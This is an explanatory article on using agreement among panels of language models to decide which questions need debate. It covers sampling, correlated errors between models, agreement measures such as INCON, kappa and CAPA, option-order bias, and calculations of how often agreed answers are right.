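# Using agreement between language models to decide which questions need debate

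## What agreement between language models is used for

Language models are computer programs that continue a text, and people use them to answer questions. Asking several models, called a *panel*, the same question gives a hint about whether an answer is right, even when nobody has the answer key. If all the models independently give the same answer, the user accepts it. If their first answers differ, the question is a *disputed question*, and the user sends it to a step that takes more computation, such as a debate in which the models read one another's arguments and may change their answers. Sending a question to this step is called *escalation*.

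*Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the whole procedure. Someone finds an old yearbook while cleaning, and by the end of the day has cleaned nothing. The models had to decide whether the more plausible cause was that (A) the person got lost in fond memories or (B) the person kept looking through things for more discoveries. ChatGPT chose (A), because old photographs absorb people. Davinci-003, another OpenAI model of the time, chose (B), because looking through things directly explains why no cleaning got done. The two models debated only because their answers differed. ChatGPT replied that losing track of time over a yearbook is a common experience and that (B) was less likely. Davinci-003 then switched to (A), and a third model, GPT-4, judged the exchange and gave (A) as the final answer. Xiong and colleagues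 count this decision as accurate, but (B) is also plausible, and the answer key records somebody's judgement about which cause is more so.

### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, 100 tokens come to about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

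A multiple-choice answer is generated text with a letter somewhere in it, and a program has to find that letter before it can compare models' answers. Xiong and colleagues instructed their models to name one option in a fixed sentence form and add a short explanation. Another method ignores the written answer and uses only the probability of each option letter as the first token. This is easy because a letter is usually one token. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), each letter from A to J is one token for all the main models. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" 0.30, with the remaining 0.25 on other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.75, gives 60% for (A) and 40% for (B).

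The shortcut can misread a model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A model may begin "I believe the answer is A", so that the first token is not an answer letter, or "A possible answer could be C", so that the first token is the wrong letter. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its first token may also have little to do with the option it finally chooses. Misreading an answer can make models on a panel appear to disagree when they agree, or hide a real disagreement.

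The 60/40 split also explains why one model can give different answers to the same question. The software normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. In ten runs, about six answers will be (A) and four (B). If the model reasons before answering, the software also samples each token of the reasoning, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

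A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and Xiong and colleagues chose zero to make their runs reproducible. Some variation remains in practice, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to the way servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally probable. Developers can no longer choose the temperature for some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs them to leave the setting out of their requests.

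### What a debate is and why it costs more

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, describe a simple form of debate. Several copies of a model answer independently, then each receives the others' answers and is told to update its own. This repeats for a few rounds. In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy got 225 through muddled algebra, while another got the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and one round later to 595. Both were copies of ChatGPT, so their disagreement came from sampling rather than a difference between models. Du and colleagues held a debate on every question, whether or not the first answers agreed.

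Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually at a higher price for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Output includes the reasoning that some models produce before the visible answer, so even a short answer can be expensive. OpenAI bills for this reasoning although the user never sees it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest current models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

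In an invented but plausible example, the question takes 100 tokens and each answer, with its argument, takes 300. At Anthropic's prices, the first answers of two models together cost about 2.6 cents. The models then debate for six turns, one after the other, each reading the question and everything written so far. The first turn requires reading 700 tokens and the sixth 2,200. Over the whole debate the models read 8,700 tokens and write 1,800, which costs about 14 cents, more than five times the price of the first answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) also attributes the extra tokens of debate to models re-reading their peers' transcripts in each round, whereas an independent answer needs only the question. Discounts for text that a model has already processed can reduce the cost of reading, but not of writing.

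### Different models, or one model asked repeatedly

*Inter-consistency* is the degree to which different models give the same answer to the same question, and *self-consistency* is the degree to which repeated samples of one model do. The term "self-consistency" comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who used it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for a method they describe as a "self-ensemble". They sampled one model many times (40 in their main experiments), had it reason in writing each time, and took the most common final answer. They hypothesized that a hard problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same answer twice.

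That hypothesis covers only some errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model fails. Sometimes the model lacks the answer and spreads its probabilities over several options, so repeated samples differ and signal a possible error. At other times it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, so repeated samples agree and give no warning. In the paper's example, a model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War (it was 1941), and a second model reading that answer assigns it a low probability. The reason for having another model on the panel is to catch errors that resampling the first would miss.

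Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn the distinction into a calculation. They take many samples from a model and compute how much these differ from one another on average, then how much they differ from the samples of other models. Subtracting the first number from the second leaves the disagreement that one model's own wavering cannot account for. Hamidieh and colleagues worked mainly with longer written answers and compared their meanings, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with option letters, where two answers differ by 0 if the letters match and by 1 if they do not:

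| Ten answers from each of two models | Disagreement within the first model | Disagreement between the models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always answers (A), the other always (B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both answer (A) five times and (B) five times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both always answer (A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one model always answers (A) and the other always answers (B), sampling either model alone would not reveal the disagreement, but comparing the two does. When each model answers (A) five times and (B) five times, the models behave identically, and any disagreement between their individual answers is due to chance. A panel that takes one answer from each model cannot distinguish these two cases, because both can produce one (A) and one (B). When both models always answer (A), all the numbers are zero whether (A) is right or wrong.

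Experiments on repeated samples of one model are cheaper to run and need access to only one system. But their findings may not apply to a panel of different models, because comparing one model's samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### Where the idea comes from

Machine learning used disagreement in this way decades before today's language models. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same data, then asking for the correct answer to whichever example divided the committee most. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (Engelson and Dagan, 1996) turned this into a rule very close to the modern one. Its program learned to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from text that a person had labelled by hand. To save that person's time, two variants of the program each labelled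 a new stretch of text, and the person corrected it only if the results differed. The corrected text was then added to the training data. For larger committees, Engelson and Dagan measured disagreement by *vote entropy*, which is zero when all members agree and rises as the votes spread more evenly over the possible answers.

A panel of language models differs from this program in two ways. When the program's two variants agreed on a mistake, it only missed a chance to learn, because nobody relied on the agreed result, whereas a panel's agreed answer goes straight to the user. Engelson and Dagan also had a reason to trust agreement that panels of language models lack. They drew their committee at random from the models compatible with the training data, so if nearly every such model gave the same result, the data supported that result. The language models on the market are not a random sample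 of this kind, because a few companies built them, partly from the same text.

Xiong and colleagues coined the term "inter-consistency" in 2023 and measured the lack of it with a score called INCON, the share of questions on which at least two models differ. They tested pairs and trios drawn from six models on up to seven sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and had the models debate only the questions they disagreed on. They wanted to see whether models could settle their differences, so they had no use for questions on which the models already agreed. They did not give saving computation as a reason.

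Later systems use the same filter for other kinds of work. In Agora-Opt, described in *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), two teams of AI agents built on different language models separately solve an optimization problem. They debate only if one team's solution fails or the two teams arrive at different values. Gorbett and Jana suggest handling high disagreement without a debate, by sending the question to a stronger model or a human reviewer, or by withholding the answer. A consumer product can also let its users decide what to do about disagreement. Model Council, from the AI search company Perplexity, puts one question to three models, and a further model merges their answers and shows where they agreed and differed, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026).

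### What has to be true for the procedure to work

Accepting the answers that models agree on and debating the rest makes sense only if the agreed answers are mostly right, few enough questions are disputed that the method saves money, and debate improves the answers to those questions.

Agreed answers have to meet the strictest standard, because nobody checks them again. If every model on the panel gives the same wrong answer, a case of *false agreement*, the procedure accepts the error. Debating every question could catch some of these errors. Du and colleagues describe cases in which all copies started out wrong and still reached the right answer through debate. Skipping debate on agreed questions gives up those corrections. How much that matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes and how serious a mistake is in the task at hand.

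The saving depends on the *escalation rate*, the share of all questions that go on to the costlier step. With the invented lengths from the earlier example, the first answers to a thousand questions cost about $26. Debating all thousand adds about $142, and debating two hundred adds about $28. The user pays for the first answers either way, so a panel that disagrees about nearly everything saves almost nothing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that a larger panel is more likely to contain at least one dissenter, so adding models can reduce the saving by raising both the cost of the first answers and the escalation rate.

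Debate has to beat simpler ways of settling a disagreement. When two models disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, so a coin toss would pick the right answer half the time, and always siding with the model that has the better record should do better. Debate can also turn a right answer into a wrong one if the wrong side argues more persuasively. On questions with more options, both models may be wrong, and then the debate has to produce an answer that neither started with. The yearbook debate ended on ChatGPT's first answer, which a user who trusted ChatGPT would have had without the debate.

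## Choosing the models and measuring how far they agree

The choice of models affects both how many questions a panel disputes and how useful the disputes are. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues published figures that allow a comparison of three pairs on PIQA, a set of 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks with two options each. They reported each model's accuracy and the share of questions that both models in a pair got right. Since exactly one model is right in any two-option dispute, subtraction gives the last two columns:

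| Pair | Accuracy of each | Both right | Disputed | Disputes in which the first model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of ChatGPT | 81% and 81% | 78% | 6% | 50% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 81% and 77% | 69% | 21% | 59% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | 95% and 81% | 79% | 18% | 90% |

The two versions of ChatGPT rarely disagreed, so few questions would have gone to debate. But the second version was right on only about 3 in every 100 questions that the first got wrong. Davinci-003 was right on 8 in every 100, although it was the less accurate model overall. In the third pair, using GPT-4's answer would have settled nine in ten disagreements correctly without any debate. ChatGPT disagreed with GPT-4 on more than a third of GPT-4's few errors, but for each of these it also disagreed on nine questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly.

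These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic holds for any pair. If one model is right on 95% of questions and another on 80%, they must disagree on at least 15%, and most of those disagreements only reflect the weaker model's lower accuracy.

More recent evidence also supports choosing models of similar ability. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed every possible trio from 15 models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to small, cheap systems, and took each trio's majority answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When Chen drew on six models of similar accuracy, combining three answers from different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than combining three samples from the best single model. A panel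 that escalates its disputes to debate does not have to accept the majority answer, so a weak member does less harm there than in a vote, though it still adds to the number of debates.

### Models that share their mistakes

Similar accuracy is not enough, because two equally good models may fail on the same questions in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured such shared errors using models' answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm supplied 71 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 questions with four options.

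For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out right answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, whereas models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair matched more often than chance. The most extreme case was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those, so comparing the two models would have exposed almost none of the errors they shared.

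Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its matching rate when the other features stay the same. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design that developers adapt, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face (Helm lacks this information for many of its models). Models of similar size also matched more often. On Helm, accuracy had a much larger effect than coming from the same company. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected matching rate rose from 60% to about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points.

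A separate test that didn't use multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. Twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and people scored some of the same pairings. Models whose scores were closer to the human scores also deviated from them in more similar ways, while coming from the same company made no clear difference. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. Models less accurate than the judge received inflated scores, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A panel of models likewise accepts a wrong answer when its members make the same mistake.

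The comparison with random choice has a weakness, which Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and their remaining errors may cluster on questions with one very plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Accurate models could then give the same wrong answer more often without having become more alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair among its 38 models, it estimates from the other 36 how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. This baseline is better for finding out whether two models are unusually alike. But for someone relying on the panel's answer, a question that misleads every model is just as harmful as a fault the models share.

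Wrong answers can match even more often in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, a minority of the models usually had the correct answer.

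Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Chen measured *error correlation*, which is 0 when two models err independently and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same questions. On a mix of easier questions, it averaged 0.53 for models in the same developer's family and 0.46 for models in different families. On MMLU-Pro, which is harder, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

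The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. A low correlation can reflect unequal ability as well as different knowledge. If one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 30%, their error correlation cannot exceed 0.51, even if the second misses every question the first one misses.

The safest way to choose models is to test them on questions from the intended field whose answers are known. The test needs to be fairly large. On 200 questions, two models that are 90% accurate each make about 20 errors, and perhaps 10 of those are on the same questions, which is too few to compare their wrong answers precisely. Tieman and Markou offer a method that needs no answer key. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a compression program could shorten two models' responses together than separately.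 Pairs whose responses had fewer patterns in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests, although the link was modest. Five-model panels chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other panels of equal ability.

### How many models

Because models share errors, each additional member contributes less than the one before. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as a number of effective votes, meaning how many fully independent votes would carry as much information as the panel's. For a panel of n models with an average error correlation of r, the formula is:

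effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. At that correlation, three models count as 1.7 votes, five as just under 2, and nine as 2.2. Adding more such models would never raise the total above 2.6. The test treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, and the correlation may be overstated. But Kohli obtained a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the models had to pick the better of two responses.

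A panel of three to five different models therefore captures most of what a larger panel would. Two models cost the least to run, but at least three are needed to show which answer is in the minority.

### Collecting comparable answers

Differences between answers should come from the models, not from differences in prompting. Each model should therefore get the same question and instructions in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the others' answers. Repeated samples from one model should also be drawn independently. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that reusing one seed (the starting number for the software's random draws) for a whole run can link a model's errors on unrelated questions. The same happened when all questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt. When Ali drew the answers independently, there was no detectable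 link.

The right temperature depends on the purpose. Kohli set it to zero, which suits a panel that takes one answer from each model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 samples per question from one model at a time and set the temperature to 1 so that the samples could differ. If a developer does not let users choose the temperature, users can ask each model several times and take its most common answer, but this multiplies the number of queries in the first step.

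The program that reads the answers can cause more trouble than the temperature. Chen's first program looked for the first option letter in each reply, and it misread wordy models so badly that Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points. The average error across all the models was 5 points. If a program misreads 5% of each model's replies at random, about 14% of the questions put to a panel of three models will have at least one misread answer, and many of those will go to debate needlessly. Reading a few dozen replies by hand, especially from the wordiest model, is a quick way to check for these mistakes.

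Some replies name no option because the model refuses, runs out of space or rejects all the choices. Ding counted these as wrong, Tieman and Markou recorded them separately, and Kohli assigned each one an option at random. Random assignment did little harm in Kohli's study, where fewer than one reply in a thousand was unreadable, but in a working panel it could turn a missing answer into apparent agreement. Dropping a model that gave no answer and comparing the rest could do the same, as could treating two unreadable replies as the same answer. It is safer to repeat the question once and, if that fails, count it as disputed.

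### When the order of the options affects the answer

Models can favour an option because of its letter or position. If every model sees the options in the same order and they all lean towards the same letter when unsure, they will agree more often than their knowledge justifies. The stronger the preference, the larger this effect. Suppose two models are guessing among four options, and each picks (D) only 15% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three. They will match on 26% of questions, hardly more than the 25% expected with no preference. If each instead picks (A) 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly, they will match on 52%.

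The user can expose such preferences by asking the question again with the options shuffled and comparing the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. If a model picks "copper" whether it is (A) or (C), the order didn't matter. But if it picks (A) both times, it has given two different answers, and its apparent certainty was about the letter. Options such as "both A and B" have to be reworded or left in place.

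Ding ran this test on repeated samples from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The 48 questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the right answer was originally at each letter 12 times. Each model answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders, and Ding took the most common answer each time:

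| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
| Questions with the same content chosen in every order | 35% | 56% |

The smaller model's most common answer changed on about two thirds of the questions when only the order of the options changed. Both models also chose (D) about 15% of the time, whichever option had that label. The drop in accuracy is less certain. With 48 questions, the smaller model's accuracy could plausibly be 35% to 65% before shuffling and 19% to 41% after, and the two ranges overlap. A bias toward certain letters would not explain the drop, because the right answers were spread evenly over the letters from the start. The instability matters more for a panel, because a model can give the same answer in dozens of samples and still change it when the options are reordered.

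The effect of option order varies from model to model. Ali rotated the options for 24 models and found that a preference for certain letters was the largest pattern in their errors apart from general skill. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and only a weak pattern remained without that model. Larger models may need less protection, but Ding's results for GPT-4.1 show that size alone does not remove the effect.

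Asking every question in all four rotations would quadruple the number of first answers needed. A precaution that takes less computation is to show each model on the panel the options in a different random order and compare the content of the options they choose. If the models share a bias toward one letter, they then tend to disagree, so the question goes to debate when it might otherwise have been treated as settled.

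### Five measures of agreement

Suppose three models answer 100 questions with four options each. All three agree on 70 questions, they split two to one on 22, and they give three different answers on 8. In the formulas below, n is the number of models, *top* and *second* are the numbers of votes for the two most popular options, and v is the number of votes for any one option. The sums run over all options that received a vote.

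| Measure | Formula for one question | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1–1–1 | Average over the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCON | 1 if any two answers differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Majority share | top / n | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.873 |
| Vote margin | (top − second) / n | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.773 |
| Vote entropy, in bits | −sum of (v/n) × log₂(v/n) | 0 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise agreement | sum of v(v − 1) / (n(n − 1)) | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.773 |

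INCON is the simplest to use because it equals the escalation rate when every disputed question goes to debate. In this example, that means 30 debates. As a description of the panel, it has two drawbacks. It counts a two-to-one split the same as three different answers, although only the split has a clear favourite. It also never falls when a model joins, because existing disagreements remain and the new model may add more. Any two of the three models in the example disagree on 23% of questions on average, while all three together reach 30%. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 questions, an INCON of 0.68. A fair comparison needs panels of the same size, so this figure does not show that they are more prone to disagree than a pair with an INCON of 0.25.

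The other measures show how divided the panel is on a question. *Majority share* is the fraction of the panel that supports the most popular answer. Ding uses it for repeated samples, where 40 identical answers out of 50 give 0.8. Its minimum depends on the number of options. With four options, 50 answers spread as evenly as possible still give 0.26. *Vote margin* is the lead of the most popular answer over the runner-up. *Vote entropy* accounts for every option that received votes. A two-to-one split gives ⅔ × 0.585 + ⅓ × 1.585, or about 0.92 bits, compared with one bit for an even split between two answers.

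With three models, all these measures put the possible votes in the same order, and vote margin and pairwise agreement have identical values. With five models, the order can differ. For example, votes of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both have a majority share of 0.6. The 3–2 vote looks more disputed by margin (0.2 against 0.4), but the 3–1–1 vote looks more disputed by entropy (1.37 bits against 0.97). Margin is better for judging whether one more vote could change the leading answer, and entropy for judging how many answers still have support.

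*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs of models that give the same answer. It helps find two models so alike that one is redundant, and its average does not automatically fall as the panel grows. But it cannot replace INCON. If the three models had been unanimous on 66 questions and split two to one on the other 34, their pairwise agreement would also have been 0.773, with 34 disputed questions instead of 30. Chen proves a related limit for errors. In a panel of three or more models, you cannot work out how often all of them fail at once from how often each model fails and how often each pair fails together. That requires counting the questions every model got wrong.

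### Correcting for chance and for accuracy

Some agreement is accidental. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two people sorting the same items into categories, subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement between two models depends on how often each one picks each letter. If both pick four letters equally often, they will match by chance on 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 25% of questions. In the example, kappa is then (0.773 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.70, averaged over the three pairs. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of options, since models that guess agree more often when there are fewer options.

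*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) argues that kappa is a poor fit for multiple-choice tests. Kappa is meant for categories with a fixed meaning, such as "healthy" and "ill", but (A) means something different in every question and the options could be in any order. Kappa also ignores which answers are correct. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81%, and kappa counts most of this as agreement beyond chance.

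An earlier measure, error consistency, does correct for accuracy, but it checks only whether both models are right or both wrong. Two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which keeps the form of kappa and changes its ingredients. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one option according to its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding the products. Chance agreement depends on accuracy:

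chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. The first part is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming they spread their errors evenly. Using probabilities instead of top answers avoids exaggerating small differences. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% almost agree, although their top answers can differ.

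Many companies do not disclose these probabilities. For their models, CAPA treats the chosen option as having a probability of 1, so a₁ and a₂ become ordinary accuracy. For a larger panel, Goel and colleagues average observed and chance agreement over all pairs before putting them into the formula. Suppose each of the three models in the example is right on 80 of the 100 questions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653, and CAPA is (0.773 − 0.653) / 0.347, about 0.35. If each were right on only 70 questions, the same votes would give a CAPA of 0.53. Less accurate models share fewer right answers, so more of their agreement must consist of shared mistakes.

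Kappa stays at 0.70 in both cases, so CAPA is the better guide when choosing a panel. However, CAPA needs an answer key, so it can be calculated only in the trial, because once the panel is in use the user has only the votes. CAPA also assumes, like the chance level of Kim and colleagues, that all wrong options are equally tempting, so a high value may partly reflect questions where one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

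Goel and colleagues used the measure to compare 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports the main finding of Kim and colleagues but is not fully independent of it, because both studies used models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also checked whether hard questions explain the trend, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on those questions.

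### Answers in free text

When models write their own answers, identical wording is too strict a test, so the program has to compare meanings. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, had several different small models answer each question and scored each answer by its average similarity to the others. They accepted the best-scoring answer if its score was high enough, and otherwise asked a much larger model. They measured similarity either by counting shared words and phrases or with programs trained to compare meanings. On questions about a supplied passage, the procedure was right 84.3% of the time, against 82.7% for the large model alone, and used 40% of the computation. On trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, it was right only 75.0% of the time, against 80.7%. Similar answers can also contradict each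 other, as "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "The treaty was signed in 1849" do, so facts such as dates and names need a separate comparison. However, two models are much less likely to write the same wrong answer by accident than to pick the same wrong multiple-choice letter, and Goel and colleagues set that chance to zero for exact matches. Questions are also harder without options to choose from. When Chen put 79 GPQA questions to a large pool of models, average accuracy was 66% with the options and 51% without them. No model in the pool gave a correct answer to 10 of the questions without the options, whereas at least one model got each question right with them.

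## How often an agreed answer is right

Two models can agree because both are right or because both chose the same wrong answer. A user can rely less on an agreed answer when shared wrong answers are more common relative to shared right ones.

### If models made mistakes independently

Take two models that are each right with probability p on questions with K options. Suppose that one model's mistakes have no connection with the other's, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Both models are then right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in one of every K − 1 such cases they happen to choose the same wrong option. The share of agreed answers that are right is therefore:

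p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / (K − 1))

If both models are right 80% of the time and there are four options, they agree on the right answer for 64% of questions and on a wrong one for 1.3%. Agreed answers are right 98% of the time, compared with 80% for either model alone, but the models disagree on the remaining 35% of questions.

An agreed answer is more likely to be right when a question has more options, because two models are less likely to pick the same wrong one by chance. Agreed answers are right 99% of the time with ten options, but 94% with two, because two wrong models must then pick the same option.

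### Adding shared mistakes

Real models tend to fail on the same questions and to prefer the same wrong option, as the matching rates of Kim and colleagues showed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models are wrong together from their error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the correlation r between their errors:

both wrong = e₁ × e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

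Two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ would both be wrong on a share e₁ × e₂ of the questions if their errors were independent. Any overlap beyond that comes from correlation between their errors, which raises the share of questions that both get right by the same amount.

For two models with error rates of 20% and an error correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are right and the chance that both are wrong are each 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, higher than if their errors were independent. Both are right on 72% of questions rather than 64%, and both are wrong on 12% rather than 4%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those joint errors, they agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions. Agreed answers are then right 72 / (72 + 7.2) of the time, or about 91%.

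| Two models, 80% accurate, four options | Both right | Same wrong option | Disputed | Agreed answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, wrong answers spread evenly | 64% | 1.3% | 35% | 98% |
| Independent errors, same wrong option in 60% of joint errors | 64% | 2.4% | 34% | 96% |
| Correlation 0.5, wrong answers spread evenly | 72% | 4.0% | 24% | 95% |
| Correlation 0.5, same wrong option in 60% of joint errors | 72% | 7.2% | 21% | 91% |
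| Identical models | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

When models share mistakes, fewer questions go to debate than should. With both kinds of sharing, the models dispute 21% of questions instead of 35%, but they agree on a wrong answer more than five times as often.

How reliable two models' agreement is depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each model is. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, two models with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, but on as many as 5% if the weaker model also gets wrong every question the better one does. A low rate of disagreement is a warning sign, and measuring it doesn't require an answer key. If a model is right on about 80 of 100 questions and a second model disagrees with it on only 5, at most 80 of the 95 agreed answers, or about 84%, can be right, however correlated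 the models' errors are.

Reducing the correlation between models' errors does not always help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and also estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one estimation method, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a different-family pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest, so a user can end up no better off with a second model that is more independent but less accurate.

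### Panels of more than two models

If errors were independent, adding a third model of the same accuracy would eliminate 93% of the false agreements in the four-option example. When models share mistakes, it eliminates only about half. This estimate uses a formula from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which attributes the correlation between models to some questions being harder than others for all of them. If models are 80% accurate, have a correlation of 0.5 and choose the same wrong option in 60% of joint errors, agreed answers are right 91% of the time for two models, 95% for three and 97% for four. The share of questions in dispute rises from 21% to 29% and then 34%.

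Liu tested the formula on seven question sets with a panel of four models from different developers. The formula uses the models' average accuracy, their error correlation and the distribution of their wrong answers, all measured on questions with a known answer, to predict the share of questions on which the whole panel will give the same wrong answer. Its predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, it predicted 15.5% and the true figure was 14.3%. A simpler version that allowed for only one tempting wrong option per question predicted 41%, so it matters whether wrong answers gather on one option or several.

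For very large panels, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations of all the pairs had predicted 2.3%. With so few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The 17 include joint failures of any kind, so the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

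### What the 2023 figures show

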